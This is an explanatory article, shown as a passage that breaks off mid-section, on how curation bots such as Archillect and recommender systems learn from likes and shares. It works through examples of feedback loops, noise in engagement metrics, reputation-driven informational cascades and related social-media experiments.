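# Feedback loops between automated content selectors and the popularity they optimise

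## How a curation bot learns from likes and shares

A curation bot is an automated account that selects photographs, drawings or links that other people have put online and posts them to its followers. It counts the likes and shares its posts receive and uses those counts to choose what to post next. Recommender systems, which choose the items each user of a service sees, work on the same principle at a far larger scale, and usually show each user a different set.

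Both kinds of software are part of a feedback loop in which popularity determines what the system selects, and what it selects affects what becomes popular. While an account is small, it has little influence on the popularity figures, and a like is mostly a response to a picture. A large account with a reputation may get likes partly because of that reputation. Its operator still receives figures, often higher than before, but it is no longer clear what they measure.

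Archillect is an image-posting bot that Murat Pak, a designer and developer, launched in the last weeks of 2014. It posted abstract forms, fashion photographs and surreal GIFs, and no person chose the individual images. In 2015, when it had a little over 31,000 Twitter followers, Pak told a journalist that people had begun to share whatever it posted because they assumed it must be good.

### The loop in five steps

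Any curation bot repeats the same cycle:

1. It finds candidates, for example by searching image sites for a set of keywords.
2. It selects. A rule scores the candidates and keeps the best. Some rules also reserve a few places for exploration: choosing some content at random, or because the bot has little data on it, in order to learn.
3. It posts the selected items to its followers.
4. It counts the reactions. The result is an engagement metric, a count or rate of reactions such as likes, shares, replies or clicks.
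5. It updates the selection rule, so that content resembling the high-scoring posts has a better chance next time.

Most of the trouble arises at step four. The number of likes on a post depends on how good the post is and on its exposure, the number of people the network showed it to. The platform ranker, which is the social network's own recommender system, controls exposure; the bot does not. Suppose one image gets 90 likes from 1,000 viewers and another gets 120 from 3,000. The second has more likes, but the first has the higher like rate (likes divided by exposure), 9% against 4%. A bot trained only on the raw count will wrongly favour the second image.

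Shares complicate this further because a share is both a reaction to a post and a cause of more exposure. If a post reaches 10,000 people, 100 of them share it, and each share reaches 200 more, the post gains 20,000 viewers, tripling its exposure. Likes from those new viewers then raise the post's raw count, even though the image hasn't changed.

Whatever the bot counts is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what its operator cares about. Pak wanted a source of visual inspiration, and likes and shares stand in for that because a program can count them.

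### How Archillect ran the loop

Archillect started from a set of keywords, including "abstract". According to VICE's *The Most Interesting Curator on the Internet Knows Exactly What You Want* (2015), a network of small programs then searched Tumblr, Flickr, 500px and other image-heavy sites for keywords and metadata. Bubblegum Club's *Archillect // The AI curating images appealing to humanoids*, which draws on the project's website, describes how the program moves from post to post and records each one's poster, image, visible audience and recent interactions. Where the results are good, the program adds related keywords to its search. Pak had to intervene a few times when the chain of keywords wandered.

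Creative Bloq's *Discover amazing photography with new web bot* explains that Archillect's algorithm picks images by their history on social media, then adjusts its selections to the attention its own posts receive. An image therefore has one record of likes from other people's posts and gains a second when Archillect posts it. The first record is less affected by Archillect's influence, as long as the bot has not already helped to make that image, or that sort of image, popular.

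Bubblegum Club's article also says that the program adjusts "the balance and threshold of keywords and picks" as attention to the posts changes. Pak has published no formula, but a natural reading is that the balance governs how often each keyword gets used and the threshold governs how strong a candidate or a result must be to count as a success. A threshold set as a number of likes has to rise as the audience grows. If 8% of viewers like a good image and 2% like a poor one, then with 1,000 viewers the images get 80 and 20 likes, and a threshold of 50 separates them. With 20,000 viewers they get 1,600 and 400, and both pass. A threshold of 5% of viewers would separate them at either size.

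Archillect could have used such a bar only if it recorded exposure, and descriptions of the bot differ on this. Art Rights' *Archillect, the digital curator invented by crypto artist Murat Pak* mentions only shares and likes. An undated magazine piece titled *Archillect* says the bot also logged views, but it is light on detail and gives no source for this, so it remains unclear whether the bot recorded exposure.

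VICE reported that the bot also took account of what kind of people shared its posts, as well as how many. According to Bubblegum Club, it favoured attention from accounts that could bring it more exposure. This fits the aim reported by both Bubblegum Club and Creative Bloq, which was to spread the posts as far as possible. One share from an account with 20,000 followers can reach five times as many people as twenty shares from accounts with 200 followers each. But a bot that gives more weight to well-connected accounts learns their taste, which may differ from that of its followers as a whole.

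Pak told Creative Bloq that the hardest part of the system was the "core", which predicts what people will like next, and that it rested on many personal assumptions and hypotheses. Without the code, outsiders cannot tell how much those assumptions shaped the feed's character and how much its followers did.

According to the magazine piece, the bot posted every 10 to 12 minutes and sent more than 273,000 tweets in total. At that rate, it made 120 to 144 posts a day and would have taken between five and a little over six years to reach that total, which is at least consistent with a launch in late 2014. If the bot waited a full day for a post's likes to come in, it would have made more than a hundred further choices before it could learn from that one.

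### Positive and negative feedback

A loop of this kind can stabilise or keep amplifying itself, and the bot's code alone does not determine which. Feedback is called negative when the returning signal opposes the change that produced it and positive when it amplifies that change, whether or not the effect is desirable.

A hypothetical bot posts images for two keywords, "sphere" and "fog", starting with half of each. Fog images always earn a like rate of 4%. After each round, the bot compares the two like rates and changes the share of sphere posts by ten percentage points for each point of difference, up if spheres lead and down if they trail.

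In the first case, the followers tire of spheres. The like rate for spheres is 6% when the feed has none, and it falls by half a point for every ten percentage points of the feed they fill. At a 50% share the rate is 3.5%, half a point below the rate for fog, so the bot cuts the share to 45%. This is negative feedback, because too many spheres lower the like rate for spheres, which leads the bot to show fewer of them.

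In the second case, sphere posts attract people who love spheres and drive others away. Their like rate starts at 2% and rises by half a point for every ten points of the feed they fill. At a 50% share the rate is 4.5%, half a point above fog, so the bot raises the share to 55%. That attracts more sphere-lovers and raises the rate again, creating a positive feedback loop.

| Round | Share of spheres if followers tire of them | Share of spheres if they attract sphere-lovers |
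|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 41.3% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 40.6% | 90.6% |
| 5 | 40.3% | 100% |

Both columns have the same balance point, 40%, where spheres and fog do equally well. The distance from that point halves every round in the first column, while in the second it grows by half every round until fog disappears from the feed. If the second bot had started at 30%, spheres would have disappeared in the fourth round, so a small chance difference at the start can decide which keyword survives.

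The like rate doesn't reveal the runaway. When the feed is all spheres, the rate is 7%, the highest it has ever been. The operator has every reason to think the bot is doing well, but it is doing well only for the people who stayed.

Real feeds probably contain both processes, with boredom acting over days and follower turnover over months. Archillect's audience did grow. Bubblegum Club later reported that it had 513,000 Twitter followers, more than sixteen times the figure in VICE. We would expect such growth if shares bring followers and followers bring shares, but press coverage and the general growth of image feeds could also have contributed.

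### What Pak reported in 2015

Pak told VICE that people now thought "whatever Archillect shares, it must be good, so they retweet it". Pak had built a "trend-getter", a program to pick up what was already popular, but it was turning into a "trend-setter". According to the article, this made it hard for the bot to identify which of its posts were actually good.

That last step is the journalist's wording. Pak's quoted words cover only the sharing and the trend-setting. Bubblegum Club's article repeats the whole story next to the figure of 513,000 followers, which can give the impression that someone confirmed the effect at the larger size, but it reuses the 2015 quotation.

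The only evidence is a statement that Pak, the bot's creator, made to one journalist. No data were published with it, such as like rates from before and after the change, and nobody posted the same images from an unknown account for comparison. Pak also had some stake in the story, since a bot gets better publicity for setting trends than for following them.

At least two other explanations would produce what Pak saw. One is that the audience grew. If 1% of viewers retweet an ordinary post, it gets 10 retweets from 1,000 viewers and 310 from 31,000, so judging by raw counts, people will seem to share anything. The other is that the bot learned its followers' taste well. It would then post few failures, so its posts would differ less from one another and their counts would bunch together, even if followers weren't blindly loyal.

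Still, the story is plausible. Art Rights notes that the images appeared without text, and on Twitter a separate account supplied the links to their sources. A follower would have seen a picture and the name Archillect. Pak told Creative Bloq that for a long time people did not guess it was a bot, and that it kept receiving job offers as a visual artist. The people making those offers had formed an opinion of the account as well as of its pictures.

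### Two claims in one remark

Pak's account, with the journalist's addition, runs together two claims that are better kept apart.

One possibility is that the engagement metric lost discrimination, meaning the probability that the better of two posts gets the higher score. This claim only makes sense if "better" is defined independently of the likes themselves. For example, the better post could be the one more followers would like if they saw it without the account name or like count. Pak's own taste is a different standard. Pak told VICE that about 60% of the posts were things Pak would not share, and that they did better than the things Pak would have shared.

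The other claim is that the data the system learns from is contaminated by its own past choices and influence. One form of contamination, usually called the source effect, is the part of a post's engagement that comes from who posted it. Another is trend-setting. If Archillect makes a style popular on Tumblr, its search programs will later find that style doing well there and bring back more of it.

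Likes from loyal followers can contaminate the bot's data without stopping it from ranking its own posts correctly. Suppose two posts would earn 80 and 20 likes on their merits, and each gets another 500 from followers who like everything the account puts out. The totals are 580 and 520, so the better post still ranks first. But the bot will underestimate the gap between them, because the ratio has shrunk from four to one to about 1.1 to one, and it will overrate both posts against any from outside the account. The worse post will start to win often only if the number of loyal likes varies by a hundred or so from post to post.

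Discrimination can also be poor without contamination. Suppose a new bot with 20 viewers and no reputation posts one image that each viewer has an 8% chance of liking and another that each has a 2% chance of liking. The better image gets more likes in only about 68% of such comparisons. In 23% the two tie, mostly at zero, and in the rest the worse one gets more. A larger audience fixes this problem, which comes from chance in a small sample, but it does not remove the 500 loyal likes and probably adds to them.

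### One stream or many

Most of the careful research on loops of this kind concerns recommender systems, so it matters how far a curation bot resembles one. Archillect sent the same stream to everybody. Suppose that of a bot's 1,000 followers, 600 like only architecture and 400 like only fashion, and that all of them see every post. Posting only architecture earns 600 likes a post, while mixing the two subjects in proportion to followers' tastes averages 520. A bot that maximises likes will therefore drop fashion altogether, and the majority's taste will crowd out the minority's. A recommender system can show each group its own subject and collect 1,000 likes for every 1,000 items it shows, so its users may end up seeing quite different things from each other.

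A recommender system normally records what it showed to whom, including the items people ignored, and it can show two versions of a page to two random groups at the same time. A curation bot has access to public counts and at best partial data on its exposure, and it cannot easily split its followers into groups. The bot's name appears on every post, whereas a recommender system usually presents items under their makers' names. The bot's followers also see many other accounts, so it has less influence over what they see than the service as a whole does.

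Recommender systems and curation bots share two features. Both get reactions only to the items they select, so they learn little about the items they pass over, and in both, an item with an early lead may get more exposure because of it. A simulation or proof about recommender systems that relies only on these features also applies to a curation bot. Measured effect sizes do not carry over, because they depend on how much exposure the system controls and how many alternatives people have. Findings about users growing more alike or further apart as a system treats them differently do not carry over either, since a bot with one stream treats all its followers the same. Studies of a service that presents items under other people's names may not measure the source effect at all, although it is central to Pak's complaint.

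## When a larger audience makes good and bad posts harder to tell apart

If VICE is right that Archillect's popularity made it hard for the bot to distinguish its good posts from its bad ones, success damaged the information the bot depends on. Arithmetic can help show whether growth can have this effect.

Discrimination is the probability that the better of two posts gets the higher score, counting ties as half. It is 1 if the metric always ranks the two correctly and 0.5 if it does no better than a coin toss.

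Here, a post's quality, q, is the like rate it would get from viewers who react only to the post itself. In the examples below, post A has a quality of 6% and post B has a quality of 4%. Any metric will separate 10% from 1% more easily than 6% from 4%, so a single figure for how well a metric separates posts across a whole feed is an average over many pairs.

### Why a fixed number of likes stops working

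Growth causes trouble most simply when the threshold is a fixed number of likes, because even poor posts pass it once the audience is large enough. Such a threshold may work only for a narrow range of audience sizes. For example, a threshold of 50 likes separates A from B only when the audience is between about 830 and 1,250 viewers. With fewer viewers A tends to fall short as well, and with more B tends to pass. A growing account can leave that range within weeks.

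With 100,000 viewers, A gets about 2,000 more likes than B, so a bot that ranks its own posts against each other will still put A first. This works as long as similar numbers of people saw both posts. Otherwise the bot needs to compare like rates, which requires knowing how many people saw each post.

Follower count is a poor substitute for exposure. *The Single-File Test* (2026) tracked one account's posts on X about web pages written by language models. The posts tended to get more impressions, X's count of how often it displayed a post, when the account had fewer followers (a correlation of −0.83). This is only one account, but it shows that exposure need not rise with followers. Suppose the platform ranker shows post A to 20,000 of a bot's 100,000 followers and post B to 40,000, and A gets 1,200 likes while B gets 1,600. Dividing likes by followers puts B ahead, 1.6% to 1.2%, but dividing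 by actual exposure correctly puts A ahead, 6% to 4%.

### A model with loyal followers and shared luck

When the selector uses rates or rankings, a growing audience makes good and bad posts harder to tell apart in the long run only if something else changes too. The model below adds viewers who react to the account rather than the post, for reasons given in the next section, and luck that affects all of a post's viewers together.

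A share s of the viewers reacts to the source alone. These viewers like posts at an average rate m, whatever the posts contain. The rest like post i at its own rate, q. The expected like rate of the post is then

$$p_i = s\,m + (1-s)\,q_i$$

Each post also receives a random shock to its like rate. It may go out at a good or bad hour, or a large account may repost it to people with different tastes. The shock has a standard deviation of t. Because all the viewers of a post share it, adding viewers does not average it away, whereas the accidents of which individual viewers happen to press the button do average out. If n people see each post, the discrimination is

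$$D = \Phi\left(\frac{p_A - p_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \dfrac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n} + 2t^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. The top of the fraction is the gap the bot hopes to see. The bottom is the typical size of the noise in that gap: the first two terms are the sampling variance of the two posts, which shrinks as n grows, and the last is the variance of their two shocks, which does not.

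In the first case, there are 1,000 viewers, no source-driven liking, a shock of one percentage point (t = 0.01) and a gap of 0.02. The sampling variance of both posts together is 0.000095 and the shocks add 0.0002, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0172. The ratio of the gap to this standard deviation is 1.16, and Φ(1.16) is 0.88. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, with m set at 5%.

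| Viewers per post | Share reacting to the source | No shared shock | Shock of 0.5 points | Shock of 1 point | Shock of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0 | almost 1 | above 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 60% | almost 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

In this model, discrimination falls when source-driven liking narrows the gap between A and B while the shared noise stays the same size. Audience growth alone never lowers it. With a one-point shock, growth raises discrimination from 0.88 to 0.92 if no viewers react to the source, and from 0.68 to 0.71 if 60% do. Source-driven liking narrows the gap from 2 points to 0.8, but without shared shocks an audience of 100,000 can still measure the smaller gap almost perfectly.

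When an account grows from 1,000 viewers, none of them loyal, to 100,000 viewers, 60% of them loyal, the measure of how well its good and bad posts can be told apart falls from 0.88 to 0.71. With a one-point shock, the larger account does worse than it did at 1,000 viewers once about 17% of its viewers are loyal, meaning they react to the source alone.

Growth also soon stops helping much. With these numbers, the shared shocks have a larger variance than the sampling noise above roughly 470 viewers, and about twenty times its variance at 10,000 viewers. Archillect had 31,000 Twitter followers when Pak spoke to VICE. If even a tenth of them saw each post, further growth could have done little to help the bot tell good posts from bad, and any increase in source-driven liking would have done harm with almost no benefit to offset it.

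### What the model assumes about noise

The result depends on the noise not shrinking with the gap. Suppose a shock affects only the viewers who look at the picture, perhaps because they saw a similar image that morning and this one now looks stale. If 60% of viewers ignore the picture, both the gap and the shock shrink to 40% of their former size, and discrimination with a large audience stays at 0.92. A quiet hour, by contrast, may reduce likes from loyal viewers as well as from the others.

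Shocks may also be proportional. A one-point shock is 20% of an average like rate of 5%, and a busy evening might well raise all likes by a fifth instead of adding a fixed number of points. Making shocks proportional changes almost nothing as long as loyal viewers like 5% of posts. But Pak described people sharing whatever the bot posted, which suggests a much higher rate. If 60% of viewers are loyal and like half of everything, the expected rates are 32.4% for A and 31.6% for B, and a proportional shock of 20% moves each by more than six points. Discrimination drops to about 0.54. This version of the model is closest to VICE's account, and in it the metric does become nearly useless for comparing two single posts.

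The formula also treats the two shocks as independent. Archillect posted every 10 to 12 minutes, so neighbouring posts went out at about the same time to much the same waking followers, and part of their shocks would cancel in a direct comparison. The effect of a chance repost by a large account would remain, because it affects only one of the posts.

Discrimination can fall for reasons other than source-driven liking. In the case with 60% loyal viewers, the expected like rates are 5.4% and 4.6%. A bot with no loyal viewers would get the same expected rates from two posts whose true qualities were 5.4% and 4.6%, and its discrimination would also be 0.71. A bot that has learned its followers' taste well could easily produce posts that close in quality. Growth may also have brought in followers with other preferences. An operator who sees only the likes can't tell these cases apart.

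### How much luck a single post carries

The most direct way to measure the size of the shared noise is to post the same thing twice. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, found 632,000 pairs in which a Twitter user had done that, changing only the spacing to get round the site's ban on exact copies. The two retweet counts had a correlation of 0.85 when the user had more than 5,000 followers and posted the second copy within 12 hours, and 0.31 for the remaining pairs.

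If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, and two copies of a post correlate at r, the chance that one showing of each of two randomly chosen posts ranks them correctly is ½ + arcsin(√r)/π. For these correlations, that is about 0.87 for the favourable pairs and 0.69 for the others. Both figures are probably too high for a bot ranking its own posts, because the pairs come from many authors, and some of the agreement between copies arises because some authors always get more retweets than others. However, a second copy reaches people who have already seen the first, which lowers the correlation for a reason that doesn't apply to new posts.

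Twitter then showed tweets in strict chronological order, so none of this noise came from a platform ranker promoting one copy over the other. On today's networks the ranker adds further shocks, mostly to exposure, although it may also change what kind of people see a post.

Timing also matters for Reddit posts that link to YouTube videos. In *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that these posts' average scores vary with the hour, the day of the week and the month. Their data also show that the normal distribution should not be taken too literally. In Reddit's largest video forum, the mean score of such posts was 306 and the median was 1. A few posts get most of the votes, so a bot that averages raw scores will learn mainly from those posts.

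*Followers do not dictate the virality of news outlets on social media* (Sangiorgio, Cinelli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a large audience does not average away the noise in engagement. The study analysed 57 million Facebook posts by more than a thousand news outlets, whose pages ranged from 10,000 to 5 million followers. Daily and weekly changes in engagement followed much the same distribution for small and large pages. If engagement varied only because followers decide independently, a page with a hundred times the audience would show relative swings a tenth as large.

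Their fitted equation for the spread of weekly changes allows a rough check of the model's assumption that most of the variation is shared. It gives a spread of about 0.39 on a logarithmic scale for a page with 25,000 followers and 10,000 interactions a week, and about 0.33 for a page ten times larger on both counts. If the variation came only from people choosing independently, the larger page's spread would be 0.12, so most of it is shared. However, these figures are totals for whole pages, and some of the shared variation comes from the news itself. A big story gets more engagement because people care about it, and a bot should learn from that.

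The effect of reposts by large accounts is harder to interpret. *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024) identifies them as a driver of spread on Twitter, but its statistical model also includes a separate term for each original post. These terms had a standard deviation of 0.77, compared with 0.43 for groups of users with different interests. Sorting the posts into ten broad topics did not account for the variation. It may reflect each post's content, but the terms also absorb any luck the post had.

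The same ambiguity affects forecasts that improve once reactions come in. In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026), a model built for the task predicted posts' scores for likes on Bluesky, a network much like Twitter. Its squared error was 5.0 with only the post, still 5.0 after half an hour of reactions, and 3.0 after three hours, a reduction of about 39%. Some of the improvement must come from appeal that the model had missed in the post, and some from chance events after posting.

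### What the poster's record predicts

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to measure luck by asking how well anyone could predict a post's spread before it begins. They did not use early reactions to make predictions, which they call "peeking", because predicting that a post will succeed tomorrow from its success today doesn't explain why it succeeds.

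Their data were 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to 100 popular English-language sites. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the first three weeks and tested it on the last. They scored it by R², the share of the variation in retweet counts that the predictions account for. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

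Content features, such as the site, the subject and how far the same link had spread before, gave an R² well below 0.05. Basic facts about the poster, such as the number of followers, gave close to 0.2. Adding the poster's past success (the average number of retweets over their last 200 tweets) raised R² to 0.42, or 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete information. Past success alone predicted almost as well as all the features together.

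This is weaker support for VICE's story than it looks, even though the name on the post seems to matter and the content hardly at all. An account with a million followers will get more retweets than one with a hundred even if every follower judges every post strictly on its merits. Because the study predicted retweet counts, the poster's record largely reflects audience size and does not show how many viewers react to the source alone. A bot ranking its own posts also only needs to compare them with each other, and differences between accounts do not affect that comparison.

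The study is more useful for estimating noise. Even with data on the poster's record, more than half of the variation remained unexplained. Luck accounts for at most that share, because the program had data on a link's subject but not on the quality of the photograph behind it. To see how much would remain unexplained with perfect knowledge, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users, where they knew exactly who started each cascade and how contagious the item was. When all items were equally contagious, at a level that matches Twitter, the best possible R² was 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% between items, it fell to 0.60.

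Differences in quality make success harder to predict, probably because the more contagious items sometimes spread very far and sometimes don't, so they account for most of the variation. A curation bot's share counts are therefore probably noisiest for its best posts, whereas the model above gives every post the same shock. The simulation concerns spreading, and like rates should be less noisy because likes don't multiply from one person to the next.

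In more recent work, who posted is again the strongest predictor of engagement. Singh, Majumdar and Kumar (2026), in *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning*, collected 32,456 Facebook posts by 162 furniture brands and predicted a score that combines reactions, comments and shares. Knowing only the brand gave an R² of 0.69, and adding features of the text, images and timing raised it to 0.82. These figures are higher than on Twitter, partly because the score is logarithmic, which reduces the influence of rare, enormous successes. The added features explained about 42% of the variation that the brand left unexplained. The rest is again a mixture of luck and qualities the software did not measure. Since the score is based on counts, some of that luck is in how many people see a post.

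Who posts is not always the main influence on a post's popularity. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) studied social networks populated by language models and found that the length and style of an agent's posts predicted how many comments they drew. Knowing which model and assigned persona had written the posts added almost nothing to the prediction. However, simulated readers are weak evidence about human loyalty, and an assigned persona is not equivalent to a reputation.

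### Whether likes within one account still reflect content

If most followers liked whatever an account posted, its better-liked posts would differ from the others only by chance, and nobody could pick them out by looking. Tan and colleagues tested this with pairs of tweets in which one author shared the same link in different words. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in retweets and asked 106 people which version was retweeted more. The average participant was right 61% of the time, and the majority of the 39 answers per pair was right for 73% of pairs.

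Software has since done better. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) paired tweets from the same company account that had similar meanings, were posted within 45 days of each other and differed widely in likes. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model of the time, picked the better-liked tweet in 57% to 62% of pairs. A smaller model they had trained on such data did so in 77% to 81%, including for companies it had not seen before. On Reddit, where the poster's name matters less, Hu and colleagues got 74% from titles alone after matching posts for the popularity of the video.

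Engagement within an account therefore carries information about content, at least for accounts of this kind. The percentages measure how well someone can guess the winner from the text, so they are not estimates of discrimination, and both Twitter studies left out the close pairs that would have been hardest. None of this work followed a single account as it grew, so it cannot show whether the information fades. The findings also may not apply to a bot known for its selections, which may have more devoted followers than a company advertising its products.

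### Judging subjects instead of single posts

The figures so far compare one post with one other. Archillect learned about keywords, and it could compare many posts for each. Every post receives its own shock, so averaging over posts reduces the shared noise, but adding viewers does not. Suppose 60% of 100,000 viewers are loyal and the shock is one point. For two keywords with qualities of 6% and 4%, discrimination is 0.71 with one post each, 0.90 with five and 0.96 with ten.

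Source-driven liking then slows the bot's learning. It shrinks the gap to 40% of its former size, and the number of posts needed to measure a gap is inversely proportional to the gap's square, so the bot needs 6.25 times as many posts to reach the same certainty. This was manageable for common keywords because the account posted 120 to 144 times a day. The delay would matter most for rare keywords and for fashions that fade before the bot has posted enough examples. The smaller gap would also make it harder to choose between individual images, since each has only one post to judge by.

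According to VICE, Pak was confident that Archillect would adapt to its new situation. On these numbers that was reasonable, provided that the bot used like rates and averaged them over many posts per keyword. If 60% of viewers are loyal and like half of everything, with proportional shocks of 20%, it would need about 350 posts per keyword to reach a discrimination of 0.95. Even then, averaging removes only shocks that differ from post to post. If the bot happens to post more spheres in the evening, when people like posts more readily, spheres will still seem more popular than they are, however many it posts.

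## Likes given to the source rather than the post

The calculations so far assumed that some share of an account's viewers reacts to the account alone. Even a careful follower who wants to like only good posts may do best to ignore their own impression of a picture if the account that posted it has a good enough record.

### When an account's record outweighs an impression

The reasoning comes from an economic theory of imitation. Abhijit Banerjee published one version in 1992, calling it herd behaviour. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently developed another in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). They define an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's action does not depend on their private information.

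In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal of its value and sees what everyone before them chose. If the first two people adopt, the third should adopt too, even with a bad signal, because two favourable choices outweigh it. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third's choice, faces the same evidence and also adopts, as does everyone after that. If each signal is right 70% of the time, their formula gives the crowd about a 25% chance of settling on the wrong choice, however many people take part.

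A curation bot's followers can end up in a similar position without seeing each other's choices. Suppose that every post is either good or bad, and that a follower likes a post if it is more likely to be good than bad. Before looking, the follower believes from the account's record that a new post is good with probability π. The follower then gets an impression of the picture, which is right with probability q. After a bad impression, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the post is good all the same:

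$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{bad impression}) = \frac{\pi(1-q)}{\pi(1-q) + (1-\pi)q}$$

The numerator is the chance that the post is good and the follower misjudges it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the post is bad and the follower notices.

If q = 0.7 and π = 0.6, the belief after a bad impression is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39, and the follower withholds the like. If π is 0.8 instead, the belief is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, and the follower likes the post anyway. Of 100 posts from this second account, 80 are good and 20 are bad. The follower gets a bad impression of 24 of the good ones and 14 of the bad ones, so most of the posts that look bad to this follower are good.

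| Belief before looking (π) | Belief after a good impression | Belief after a bad impression | Share of good posts the follower likes | Share of bad posts the follower likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |

When π is greater than q, the belief stays above one half even after a bad impression. The follower then likes everything, so a like carries no information about the post. If an account's record is so poor that π is below 1 − q, which is 0.3 here, the follower likes nothing.

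Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case in which the person with the most accurate signal chooses first and everyone else copies that choice. A bot that posts an image is in much the same position as that first person, and π measures how accurate its followers believe it to be. They also show that later people do better if the first person is slightly less accurate than they are, because they then see more than one independent judgement. For a bot that learns from likes, a reputation of 0.69 would therefore be more useful than one of 0.71.

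The tipping point depends on how selective followers are. Most people like only a small fraction of what they see, so they may want to be more than 50% sure that a post is good before liking it. A follower who needs to be at least 80% sure will like a post despite a bad impression only if π is above about 0.90, and will like one after a good impression only if π is above about 0.63. Likes from selective followers therefore stay informative at a reputation that would make less selective followers like everything.

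A more basic doubt is whether a viewer can be wrong about whether a picture is good. If "good" means only "I enjoy looking at this", a follower's impression is always right, q is 1, and no reputation can outweigh it. The model makes better sense for shares, because someone who shares a picture is guessing what their own followers will think of it, and a popular account's record is evidence about that. Pak's remark was about retweets. Pak said people retweeted the posts because they assumed the posts must be good, which is close to the model's condition for a cascade.

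### The name on a post and the likes already on it

A follower who likes a post because they trust the account produces a source effect, whereas the count effect is the engagement a post gets because of the likes it already visibly has. The two are easy to confuse in practice, since a popular account's posts tend to have both a well-known name and a high like count.

The source effect is present before anyone has reacted to a post, and it applies to all of an account's posts. The count effect depends on who happens to see a post first, so two equally good posts from the same account can end up with different numbers of likes. In the discrimination formula, the source effect increases the proportion of viewers who ignore the content, while the count effect mainly adds to the luck common to a post's viewers. The count effect can also widen a real difference in quality, if the early likes reflect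 one. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on recommender systems, describes a similar concept called conformity bias, in which public opinion skews the reactions a system records, so that they misrepresent what users prefer.

The two effects can combine. At π = 0.6 and q = 0.7, the account's reputation is too weak to start a cascade. But if followers can see what earlier followers did, a like from the first viewer raises the next viewer's belief to 0.78, which is above q, so everyone from then on likes the post whatever their own impression. A bad post has a 30% chance of impressing its first viewer. The chance that it ends in a cascade of likes is about 38%, because some posts fail with the first viewer and recover with the second. For a good post it is about 89%.

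This calculation requires followers to know how many people chose not to like the post, though Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a summary, such as adoptions minus rejections, is enough. A site that displays up-votes minus down-votes comes close to providing that summary, but on a network that displays only likes, a low count may mean that few people have seen the post.

### An experiment that hid the names

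Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues (2023), in *Identity effects in social media*, measured the source effect directly on a news site where users vote on each other's comments. According to MIT Sloan (2022), the experiment lasted 89 weeks and recorded how more than 6,400 viewers responded to nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 people. For each viewer, the site randomly showed or hid the name on each comment. According to an early summary, Taylor (2014), in *New Working Paper*, 5% of viewers saw any given comment without a name. Because viewers were assigned at random, any systematic difference in how the two groups responded must be due to the name itself.

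Showing commenters' names helped those who had earned many up-votes in the past and hurt those with poor records. Taylor and colleagues report that identity cues accounted for 28% to 61% of the variation in voting associated with the commenter's reputation, how much the commenter had posted, and whether the commenter and viewer had voted for each other. The analysis does not show the much stronger claim in MIT Sloan's press release that names explained over half of the variance in users' decisions to vote up or down.

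Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, reran the analysis on the same data and explained how the percentages were calculated. In the original results, when viewers could not see the commenter's name, a one-unit rise in reputation went with a rise of 0.424 in up-votes, in the statistical model's units. Showing the name added 0.163, which is 28% of the total of 0.587. The other 72% of the link between reputation and up-votes was there even when the name was hidden. For down-votes, the name's share was 61%. The model as a whole explained only about 7% of the variation in up-votes and 4% in down-votes.

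The model allows for each commenter's usual level of votes, so it compares the same people when their reputations were higher and lower. That makes it unusually relevant to a bot whose reputation is growing. If the bot's followers behaved like these viewers, most of the extra likes that came with a better reputation would not depend on its name. They might reflect better posts or a move to more popular subjects.

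The results on how much people posted are more worrying for a bot. The more a commenter had posted, the fewer up-votes their comments got from viewers who could not see the name. Showing the name offset about 60% of the difference. Archillect posted more than a hundred images a day. If its name has the same influence, likes from followers who recognise the account could hide part of a decline in how people respond to its pictures.

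Names also made people vote faster, which Taylor and colleagues consider consistent with people using mental shortcuts. In the Bayesian model, a quicker look would probably make a person's impression less reliable, so a good name could weaken the judgement that would otherwise counteract its influence. If q falls from 0.7 to 0.6, an account needs a reputation of only 0.6 for its followers to start ignoring what they see.

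For votes alone, Chand and colleagues get a range of 26% to 60%, almost the same as the original. Their overall range of 15% to 60% makes the effect look weaker only because the 15% is for replies, which the original range left out. They confirm the calculation, but they use the same data, so their work cannot show whether names matter as much on other sites.

The cascade model predicts that names make it harder to tell an author's good comments from their bad ones. These percentages don't measure that, because a name could raise all of an author's scores by the same amount without changing their order.

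### An experiment that added one vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested the count effect in 2013, also on a news site with votes on comments. MIT News reports that the experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. According to Science News' *Online ‘likes’ multiply themselves*, the researchers randomly gave each new comment one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote.

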